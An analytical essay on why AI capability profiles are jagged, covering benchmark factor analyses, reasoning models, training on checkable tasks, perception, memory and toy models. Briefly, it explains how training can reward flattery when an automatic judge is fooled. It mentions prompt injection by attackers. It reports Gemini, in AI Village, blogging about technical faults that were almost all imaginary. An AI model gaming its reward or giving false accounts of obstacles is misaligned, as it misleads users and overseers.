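A model scores highly on this component if it is better at working as an agent, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general level would suggest. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

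The pattern may hold beyond one dataset. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two components were enough to predict missing scores. From a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict the rest with a median error of about four points. All 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the first component. On the second, four of the top five models were Claude models, and competition mathematics was at the opposite end. However, this dataset overlaps with the earlier one because both draw on widely published scores.

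Epoch describes two worlds that could produce a large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things, like the carmaker described earlier that improves its brakes, engine and radio for the same launch.

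Benchmark scores would look much the same whether abilities rise together because they share an underlying cause or because developers work on many of them at once. Epoch AI treats "Claudiness", the distinctive pattern of strengths and weaknesses in Claude models, as slight evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became excellent at that work without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The gap may since have narrowed. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general level in mathematics. That result doesn't favour either explanation until we know whether Anthropic worked on mathematics directly or the models improved at it as a result of other work.

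### What a correlation leaves out

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make AI uniformly general. Suppose three successive models get these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Clock reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Third | 90 | 15 | 75 |

The correlation between ability in mathematics and ability with clocks is 0.997, and the rank correlation is 1. In a principal component analysis, one component would account for almost all the variation. Yet the third model is excellent at mathematics and still nearly useless with clocks, and the gap between the two abilities has grown fivefold.

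This happens because a correlation ignores the average score on each test and the size of the gains. If the clock scores were 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the correlation would be the same. Analysts usually put every benchmark on a common scale before looking for components, which removes the same information. The abilities in this example rise together in the sense that a model that is better at one is also better at the other, but their levels and rates of progress differ.

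The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one score for each model, and Epoch AI also publishes versions for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the three rise at the same pace on a chart because Epoch scales the narrower indices to match the general one. The indices can therefore show that one company's models are relatively strong at mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

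Equal differences in the table's points may not be equal differences in ability. Going from 5 to 10 on a clock test, for example, needn't be half as large an improvement as going from 10 to 20. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size. Benchmark scores give a rough order, and an index such as Epoch's gets its units from an assumption about how ability turns into scores. One common assumption is that ability can be measured by the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On that scale, the gap between mathematics and clocks in the example still grows, from about 1.6 to 3.9, but much less dramatically than it does in points. Forecasters therefore need to say which scale they are using when they describe how fast a gap is changing.

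### Comparing models released years apart

Scores on unrelated abilities can correlate across AI models because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged four to eighteen, those with bigger feet would know more words. Foot size and vocabulary have little to do with each other, but both grow with age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will tend to correlate highly with each other, even if they would rank current models differently.

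A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two unrelated abilities each improve by 10 points a year, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then:

correlation = variance due to the trend / (variance due to the trend + variance around it)

If the models are released evenly over six years, the trend contributes a variance of 300 and the scatter 100, so the correlation is 0.75. If they are all released within one year, the correlation falls to 0.08. Two abilities that share only steady progress could therefore have a correlation like Epoch's median.

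Epoch's example is METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

Researchers can correct for this by estimating how well a model should perform given its release date, then looking only at how far each model is above or below that estimate. When Zhu did this with data from July 2026, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the data covered only 96 configurations, so the true fall could have been anywhere from zero to 33 points.

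A substantial common factor probably remains after correcting for release date. Among models released at about the same time, those that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at programming and science. Differences in funding might explain this, since a company with more chips and staff can do more work on every ability. That would produce a common factor even in Epoch's contingent scenario.

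Size is another possible explanation, and it would be a true shared cause, because enlarging a model could affect all its abilities. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor among 591 models correlated at about 0.6 with their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the predicted effect of size from the scores of open models. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size seems to explain part of the common factor but far from all of it.

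These methods can also correct too much, because the improvement over time that they remove is partly real. If a better training method in 2024 improved every ability at once, it would be a shared cause, yet correcting for release date would remove much of its effect. We can use the corrected figures to judge whether strong models are strong across the board for their time, but they are little help in explaining why all the abilities improved from one year to the next.

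### The rise and fall of G

Psychologists call the common factor in people's mental test scores *g*, for general intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for an equivalent in AI and asked whether it had become stronger or weaker. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with scores available for 42% of the model-benchmark pairs.

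Among 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, or 77% after a correction for release date. In human tests it typically accounts for 40–60%. By this measure, AI has a stronger general factor than people do, even though its profiles are more jagged. However, the comparison favors AI because the models range from weak to excellent, like a group of children of very different ages, and a wide range of ability raises the first component's share.

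Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and used four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 developers all trained bigger models on more data, so their models differed mainly in scale. Companies then began to specialise, building reasoning models, models trained for code and models that use tools, and abilities stopped rising together.

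The story is plausible, but three or four models are far too few to establish it. At most *n* − 1 components can describe the differences among *n* models. The first component must therefore account for at least a third of the variation with four models, and at least half with three, even if the four abilities are unrelated. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and a test against randomly shuffled scores didn't confirm a further component in any period large enough to test.

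The best-supported part is a fall from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, using five benchmarks and seven models in each. Models within a period were released close together, so differences in release date have little effect on these figures. But one unusual model among seven could account for much of the change, and ceiling effects could account for some of it. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are largely chance, and correlations with other tests will fall even if no model has specialised.

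Krakauer also subtracted the first component from all the scores and looked at what was left. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks now had negative correlations, which Krakauer reads as a sign of trade-offs that the general factor had hidden. Some of this is just arithmetic. The first component was close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. If a model is above its own average on one test, it has to be below it on others. The average correlation that this produces among *k* benchmarks of equal variance is:

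−1 / (*k* − 1)

With five benchmarks, the average correlation expected without trade-offs is −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24, so the average gives no evidence of trade-offs. The individual pairs are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

Zhu's first component, which explained 79% of the variance in July 2026, suggests that the general factor wasn't weak by then. It should have been if it had kept falling as it seems to do in the table. However, the 79% figure comes from different benchmarks and isn't corrected for release date.

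### One factor, three or eight

Earlier researchers disagreed about how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three in a sample of 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in 591 models. Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. They disagreed partly because different statistical rules keep different numbers of factors from similar data, as Zhu points out.

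The ADeLe Team, which developed a different way of measuring AI abilities, adds that the tests are too few and too similar to cover the full range of mental work, and that the models being tested keep changing. Factor analysis finds an ability only if the people or models in the sample differ in it. In a sample of healthy adults, it would miss the ability to count to ten, because everyone has it, and any ability that nobody has.

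Component analysis is worst at finding the weaknesses that models share, so it can miss an important kind of jaggedness. If every current model were equally bad at reading clocks, clock reading would contribute nothing to any component, and an analyst could conclude that a single factor explains everything.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, though the ADeLe Team thinks these claims are inconsistent. The underlying abilities are components that describe how models differ from each other, so they don't show how a model differs from people, which is what jaggedness describes. The three models in the clock example have a single component and a very jagged profile.

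The team instead decides on the abilities in advance. ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) has 18 dimensions, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. For each dimension, a written guide describes what a question at each level of difficulty demands. In spatial and physical reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, and picturing where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3. A language model used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model with an ability of 4 on one dimension should correctly answer about half the questions that are at level 4 on that dimension and no higher on any other.

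A model's scores on these scales don't depend on which other models are in the sample, so an ability that every model lacks still shows up as a low score. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an August 2026 post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, plots the scores of 21 models against their release dates. The lab combined the dimensions into ten groups, and the best scores rose in all ten, mostly in straight lines, without stalling in any of them.

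These results are useful evidence against the idea that some abilities have stopped improving. They are weaker evidence of a shared cause, because ten separately funded projects could also raise scores on ten abilities. The questions were text only, so the test didn't cover vision, where today's models are weak. No question was above level 5, which makes the best models' scores less reliable. The sample included no Claude models.

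### Putting people on the same scale

These components don't show how models compare with people, because no people took part. The same lab, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to make that comparison in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* by treating groups of people as if they were extra models. It placed published human scores, from crowd workers up to top performers, on a single scale like Epoch's index.

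When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, average people came out as more capable than experts with PhDs. This happened because researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions and visual puzzles, which were hard for AI, so the scale gave a lot of credit for correct answers. Experts had mostly taken difficult science exams, on which even they made mistakes. The lab got a sensible order by removing the eight benchmarks that people find easy and AI found hard, but those are the benchmarks on which jaggedness is most obvious.

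In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four axes. Each person or model now has four abilities, and each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights for how much it depends on each ability. The scoring rule is:

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty)

Here *c* is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 for questions with four options, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

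σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

An invented example shows why one axis of ability isn't enough. Suppose an average person has an ability of 1 at puzzles and −1 at science, and a model has the reverse. A puzzle test has a weight of 2 on puzzle ability only, and guessing earns no points. A four-option science exam has a weight of 2 on science ability only. Both tests have a difficulty of 0.

| | Puzzle test | Science exam |
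|---|---|---|
| Average person | 88% | 34% |
| Model | 12% | 91% |

This table is easy to reproduce with two axes but impossible with one, because on a single axis, whichever of the person and the model is higher should do better on both tests.

The lab didn't choose the axes in advance. It let the data determine them and then named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most. This is how the best models compared with people:

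| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, research mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Common sense, school science | Unknown, since no recent model has taken most of them |

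People and models can disagree sharply about what is hard, even though one component accounts for most of the differences among models. Adding people to the sample introduces new differences, as the ADeLe Team's explanation would suggest. The four-axis version also predicted scores the lab had withheld far better than a single axis could.

The placings are much less certain than they look in the table. The lab had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six for each person or model. Some human figures come from very few people. Three volunteers provided the average human score on VPCT, and a single computer science student represents skilled non-specialists on one mathematics test. The puzzle result may also be out of date, because the ARC-AGI puzzles help define that axis and GPT-6 Astra now has a near-perfect score on the latest version.

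With so little data, repeated runs of the statistical model produced different sets of axes until the lab added two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that each new release in an AI model family tends to be slightly better than its predecessor, and by more when more time separates the two. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the rest, mainly on the agentic axis.

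The assumption that new releases tend to be better is reasonable, but it makes it easier to find that abilities rise together. The four-axis model therefore isn't independent evidence that they do. It is better evidence about the levels of the abilities.

The scoring rule also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, because it adds them together. That may be fine for an exam, but for work such as running a shop, Mollick's opposite view, that a system is only as good as its worst component, seems closer to the truth. The lab tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, but couldn't get the calculation to converge.

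### Whether one method lifted several abilities

Abilities have moved together across models, but correlations alone can't show why. A sudden change in how developers train models would be more informative, because researchers could see which scores changed in response. Something close to this happened in September 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

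Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four metrics and checked how well they predicted later results. One straight line for reasoning models and another for other models gave the best fit on three of the metrics: Epoch's general index, METR's measure of task length (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

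The metrics overlap, which weakens the evidence that one method lifted several abilities. Epoch's general index includes several of the mathematics tests, and METR's tasks are largely about software. Epoch notes that the gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models hardest. Several other things also changed over the same few months, including how much computing power models used to answer each question.

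The timing doesn't match exactly either. An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration in the general index to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, and the acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests that the two measures might share an error, since researchers design new benchmarks to suit the models of the day. This seems less likely to explain the mathematics result, because Epoch compared models on individual questions, including very hard ones.

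Scores on the fourth metric, WeirdML V2, kept improving at the same steady rate as before. The benchmark gives models unusual machine-learning problems and only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress didn't accelerate because developers hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also warns that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

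If the result holds, a common factor is of little help in predicting which abilities the next improvement will raise. WeirdML had a weight of 0.26 on Epoch's general component, slightly more than the easier tiers of FrontierMath or SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Based on those weights, one would have expected a method that sped up progress in mathematics and programming to do the same for WeirdML.

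The ADeLe data give some reason to think that the benefits of reasoning training can still spread quite far. Larger models did better mainly on the dimensions that measure knowledge. Reasoning models did better on logic and abstraction, as one would expect, but also on understanding what other people think and feel, which is very different from checking a proof. These comparisons are between finished models, so other differences in training could be responsible. But they suggest that scale and reasoning training each improve a group of abilities. That falls between Epoch's deep world, where a single cause improves all abilities, and its contingent world, where every ability needs separate work.

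## Why capability profiles are uneven

Each proposed cause of jaggedness implies a prediction about whether abilities will improve one at a time or together. Suppose a model miscounts the coffee mugs in a picture. If the cause is too little practice at counting, more practice would fix that and perhaps not much else. But if the model's vision is poor in general, improving it would also help the model read charts and click on the right button.

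### Training on tasks that a computer can check

The most popular explanation is that developers can train models much harder on some tasks than on others. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) describes a fourth stage of training that became standard during 2025. Developers already trained language models to predict huge amounts of text, then to imitate good answers, and then to give answers that people preferred. The new stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model practises tasks whose results a computer can check automatically.

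In a common version of this method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the average:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward for that problem

Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

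This training doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reach the answer. Karpathy notes that models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches. Developers would have struggled to teach these methods by example because they didn't know which ones suit a language model best.

Mathematics and programming are ideal for this kind of practice. Code passes or fails its tests, usually within seconds, and the model can try again as often as its developer likes. Karpathy says that abilities "spike" near such tasks. By contrast, Toner notes that a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. If a proof takes one second to check and a strategy takes one year, a developer could check about 31 million proofs in the time it takes to judge one strategy. Some everyday tasks are just as hard to score, such as Toner's example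 of planning the summer for two or three children whose friends are going to different camps with different dates and reviews.

Programming itself offers some evidence for this explanation. In a talk to start-up founders, Karpathy complained that AI-written code works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). He suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough. This is only one programmer's impression, but it compares how well the same model's code works with how well it is written, so differences in model size or computing power can't explain the gap.

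Automatic checks can also miss mistakes. Karpathy built an app whose users signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service. His coding agent matched payments to accounts by email address, although a user's Google and Stripe addresses can differ. The code would have passed a test in which the customer used the same address for both.

### Fast progress on well-specified tasks

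METR's study of Anthropic, which concerned well-specified tasks, found that recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from every developer included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

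Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If automatic checks drive progress, we would expect AI to improve faster on well-specified tasks. But to tell whether it is improving faster on these tasks than on vaguer ones, we would need a comparable rate for the vaguer ones. Epoch AI, which also found an acceleration, cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

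METR has begun to test models on tasks that are hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz still expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

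More of this training could improve one ability or many, depending on what a model learns from it. A model that learns to solve one kind of puzzle might get better only at similar puzzles, in which case developers would have to build a practice environment for every ability. But it might also learn to break problems into parts, which is useful for almost any task. That may be why reasoning models in the ADeLe data also did better at understanding what people think and feel.

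A good automatic judge could make many vague tasks checkable at once. Karpathy thinks developers can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a council of language models to judge writing. But training exploits a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 95% of good essays, every bad essay written in a flattering tone, and no other bad essays. If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, good essays earn 0.95 on average and flattering bad ones earn 1, so training will favour flattery. If models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, they probably aren't yet reliable judges of open-ended reasoning.

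### What developers put into the training data

Automatic checks can't be the whole explanation, because many checkable tasks never enter the training. Karpathy now gives two conditions for a spike: a computer can check the task, and AI companies care about it. The companies build more practice environments for programming than for most other things because programming is worth more money. A summary of the talk, which Karpathy had an AI model write, turns this into a rough formula:

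capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

None of these quantities has a unit, so nobody could use the formula to calculate a spike. But because the formula multiplies them, it predicts no spike on a task that developers ignore, even if a computer can check the task perfectly.

Karpathy's example is the large improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He thinks it was so large because someone at OpenAI decided to add a lot of chess data to GPT-4's training data. Some people had taken the improvement as a sign of general progress.

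If Karpathy is right that adding chess games to the training data made GPT-4 better at chess, an observer who saw it beat its predecessor at chess, law exams and programming could easily have credited all three gains to one cause, even though the chess gain had its own. Chess games contain little that would help anyone draft a contract, so adding them probably improved only chess. However, Karpathy is cautious about the fact his argument rests on, saying only "I think it is public information". GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so to measure the effect of the chess games, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the games and one without.

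Data can also have a broad effect. Better filtering, which Patel and Han found to be one of the main advances in training data since 2019, improves the text on every subject. Adding chess games and improving the filter both change the data, but they support opposite forecasts.

Some repairs seem narrower still. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", which Karpathy says has since been patched. But in the same talk he noted that the best models might still advise walking to a car wash, the same mistake that chatbots made about the repair shop. The two questions have little in common except that people find both easy, so there was no reason to expect that fixing one would fix the other.

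### Perception

Some weaknesses are hard to explain by a lack of automatic checks. Toner recalls that the best models of 2024 could answer about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science but struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. A simple program could draw millions of such pictures and label each with the correct answer, so this task is as easy to check automatically as arithmetic.

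One possible reason is that models learn much of what they know about pictures from captions, which rarely mention how many times lines cross. Another possible reason, on Karpathy's account, is that AI companies didn't care enough about crossing lines. But this explanation makes the account harder to test, because its supporters can credit the checks when a checkable ability is strong and blame a lack of attention when it is weak. A fair test would measure the companies' attention separately, for example by counting the practice problems of each kind before looking at the scores.

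Poor visual perception can spoil work that doesn't seem very visual. In AI Village, a project that gives AI models a computer and a goal, Google's Gemini had to sell merchandise online. It later wrote a blog post about technical faults that had held it back, such as a "publish" button that didn't respond. According to an editor's note, almost all of these faults were imaginary, and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place. The model could write product descriptions and a blog post, but it couldn't reliably click a button or work out why nothing had happened.

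Better visual perception would probably improve many abilities, including reading charts, using software and checking medical images, but it would do little for written proofs. If one such improvement raised scores on both office work and radiology in the same release, the scores would be correlated, but the shared cause would affect only tasks that depend on sight. Perception is also a plausible reverse salient, a lagging component that holds back the whole system.

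### Memory that lasts

A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed once training ends. During a task, the model can also use the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. That text is gone when the task ends unless someone saves it. Without a saved record, a model that learns on Monday how a client likes reports written will have to learn it again on Tuesday.

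A model that doesn't improve with practice could look strong or weak depending on how long the job lasts. Suppose a new employee makes mistakes on 20% of tasks and cuts that rate by a tenth each week, while a model makes mistakes on 5% of tasks every week. The model is more accurate at first, but the employee eventually overtakes it.

| Time on the job | Employee's mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
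| At the start | 20% | 5% |
| After 14 weeks | 4.6% | 5% |
| After a year | 0.1% | 5% |

The same, unchanged model would test well ahead at the start and far behind a year later. The earlier finding that AI agents beat experts at research tasks lasting two hours but lost at 32 hours fits the same pattern, though memory is only one of several possible reasons for it.

Developers can partly make up for a model's lack of memory by letting it keep notes. Karpathy has AI agents compile documents into a permanent wiki, with summaries, links and a record of contradictions. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences. It is less clear that they can replace practice, since reading a good description of how to negotiate does not make someone a good negotiator.

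Lasting memory would probably help with every job that people learn by doing, so it is one of the best candidates for improving many abilities at once. The evidence for this is mostly argument, though. To test it directly, researchers could give two copies of a model the same varied work for several months, let only one learn from it, and count the kinds of work at which that copy became better than the other.

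### Work that doesn't fit the model

Toner's other causes have more to do with the work than with the model. One is whether the facts a task depends on fit into a context window. A program's code is already text, so a user can paste it in. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague at Georgetown who manages a research centre's finances. The colleague uses several awkward websites, knows which official instructions are out of date, and knows whom to call for an exception. Much of the job is staying on good terms with those people.

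Toner expects that a model built for this job would work only for Georgetown, and that other organisations would each need their own. That suggests progress would come one workplace at a time. But organisations could also change the work to suit the model. Karpathy wants companies to rewrite their software and instructions for AI agents instead of for people who click through menus. If many did, the same model would suddenly be useful in many more offices without becoming more capable.

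Another cause is that people try to make the model fail in some settings but not in others. Scientists and research assistants want the AI to get things right. But on the open web, an attacker can hide instructions in a page that an AI agent reads (prompt injection), and in military work the adversary may be a government.

The chance of seeing a failure can differ enormously between users of the same model. Suppose a model mishandles one message in a thousand, roughly at random. Someone who sends it 20 ordinary messages has a 2% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker who can try 5,000 has a 99% chance. A defence against one prompt injection trick would only send attackers to look for another, but a defence that worked against every kind would open up many uses at once, from customer service to handling email.

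The last cause of uneven capabilities that Toner gives is that many jobs involve physical work, including some that seem to need only thought. An event planner can do most of the job by computer but may do it worse without walking around the venue. In some areas of materials science, robots can already mix a compound and measure its properties. Toner's husband, a chemist, works in a lab where researchers build their own parts, find out why they don't fit and build them again. Toner once saw a takeaway container taped to the equipment there. A robot that mixes powders would be little use in that lab, so labs may have to be automated one kind at a time.

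These well-chosen examples aren't measurements, but they show that people could find AI very uneven in practice even if its abilities were all at the same level, because some work would still be easier to hand over to it.

### Gaps between known points

Unevenness may not need a special cause at all. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all possible tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. An AI system knows the right answers at certain points scattered along it. Between two of these points, the right answer drifts unpredictably, and the system makes the best guess it can by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. Its expected squared error on a task is:

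error = distance to the known point on the left × distance to the one on the right / length of the gap

The error is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre gap and 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 in the middle of an 8-metre gap. The average error over all the tasks in a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans, an economist, compares the system to a bridge whose known points are its pillars. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is:

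0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A randomly chosen task lands in a larger-than-average gap for the same reason, since longer gaps contain more tasks. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Its size depends on how unequal the gaps are:

average gap around a random task = average gap × (1 + *v*²)

Here *v* is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. If all gaps are equal, *v* is 0 and there is no penalty. For the bridge, *v* is 0.6, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 again. If the known points fall completely at random, *v* is 1 and the gap around a random task is twice the average. For example, if such points are 5 metres apart on average, someone who starts at a random task will walk an average of 5 metres in either direction before reaching a known point, so the gap they are in is 10 metres long on average.

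In Gans's model, scaling up an AI system adds more known points. This is what happens to the bridge if an engineer puts a new pillar in the middle of every span:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short span | 2 m | 1 m |
| Long span | 8 m | 4 m |
| Average span underfoot | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Average error | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Share of the walk on long spans | 80% | 80% |

The average error halves, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and take up 80% of the walk. Gans concludes that scaling makes a system more reliable without making it less jagged, which could explain why models with excellent benchmark scores still fail in surprising places.

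Only the relative unevenness survives, though. The difference in average error between long and short spans falls from 1 to 0.5, and with enough pillars it would become too small to matter. A user who needs an average span of under 6 metres could accept the new bridge but not the original. Pueyo's argument about outgrowing the human level works much the same way.

In this model, a jagged system can also make broad progress. When developers add points all along the line, the expected error falls for every kind of task, so abilities improve together but remain unequal. A single new point, however, helps only the tasks in the gap where it is added. Placing one pillar in the middle of each 8-metre span cuts the average span underfoot to 3.6 metres, while using twice as many new pillars cuts it only slightly further, to 3.4 metres. A developer who knew where the largest gaps were would therefore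 have good reason to repair weaknesses one at a time.

Gans built the model to study how people decide whether to use AI, and it isn't evidence about what happens inside an AI system. Its gaps also fall at random, whereas real AI systems share weaknesses, such as poor vision, that random gaps in separately built systems wouldn't produce. Gans notes that one could extend the model by making known points scarcer in some regions, which would keep those regions hard even for a very large system.

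### A network with two things to learn

Researchers seldom know what a large model must work out along the way to complete a task. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by inventing a task with two known layers and training small neural networks on it.

A network receives a series of boards, each with four weights placed in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to find the total weight in each slot. The upper layer is to predict what kind of board will come next, which depends only on slot 1 and a hidden switch. A low total in slot 1 turns the switch off, a high total turns it on, and a medium total leaves it unchanged.

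| Switch | Chance that the next board is low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Two identical boards can therefore require different predictions, depending on what came before. There are only 24,435 possible sets of slot totals, so Tsiokos could test a network on every one.

In the main experiment, Tsiokos trained networks only to predict, without telling them the slot totals. He then tested what the networks had learned about the lower layer by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to their internal activity. The probe read the total of slot 1 correctly 97–98% of the time, but the totals of the other four slots only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned addition unevenly, doing it well only where their predictions needed it.

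The networks' predictions were jagged too. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass, but on some specially constructed sequences, the predicted probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, as much as if the switch were in the wrong position. When the networks mistook one kind of board for another, the slot 1 total was usually close to a cutoff between low, middling and high.

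Further experiments changed one thing at a time. When Tsiokos trained a network to calculate the totals as well and fed its results into the prediction, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. Supplying correct totals helped more, but how much depended on their format. Networks misread at most two boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. This may be because 12 and 13, which fall on opposite sides of a cutoff, are almost the same as numbers but completely different as separate inputs.

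So uneven learning of the lower layer accounts for part of the failure. The range from 1.3 to 17 is too wide to summarize as a single percentage, and some predictions were still wrong even when the totals were perfect.

If large models learn in the same way, training on one task will give them only as much of the underlying skill as that task needs, and a second task may need a different part of it. Progress would then spread more slowly than one might hope. Training can even undo earlier gains. In an experiment by Tsiokos, a network calculated every total correctly until a single update, meant to improve its predictions, introduced mistakes. The update did not cause mistakes when it was blocked from changing the part of the network that did the adding.

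There are good reasons to doubt that large models behave like this. The networks had only a few dozen internal units, and Tsiokos trained three for each full comparison. More importantly, they were trained on only one task, and four of the five totals were useless for it. A language model learns from text on almost every subject, so a skill that one task doesn't require may be essential to many others. Broad training might therefore fill in the missing parts of a skill, or it might cause more of the interference that spoiled the addition. Tsiokos leaves testing larger systems to future work.

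## Whether the gaps are closing

If developers have mostly just neglected AI's weak areas, those areas should catch up once developers work on them, but weaknesses that come from how models process images or retain information may last for years. To find out which is happening, researchers need a measure of unevenness that they can apply to successive models.

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed a jaggedness index designed to track whether the gaps are closing. It measures how widely a model's capped *z* values (its distances from the human average) spread across a set of tasks.

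### One index, two tasks

Morris and colleagues compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor on the same two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics | *z* | Puzzles | *z* | Mean *z* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2 of 15 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 of 15 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

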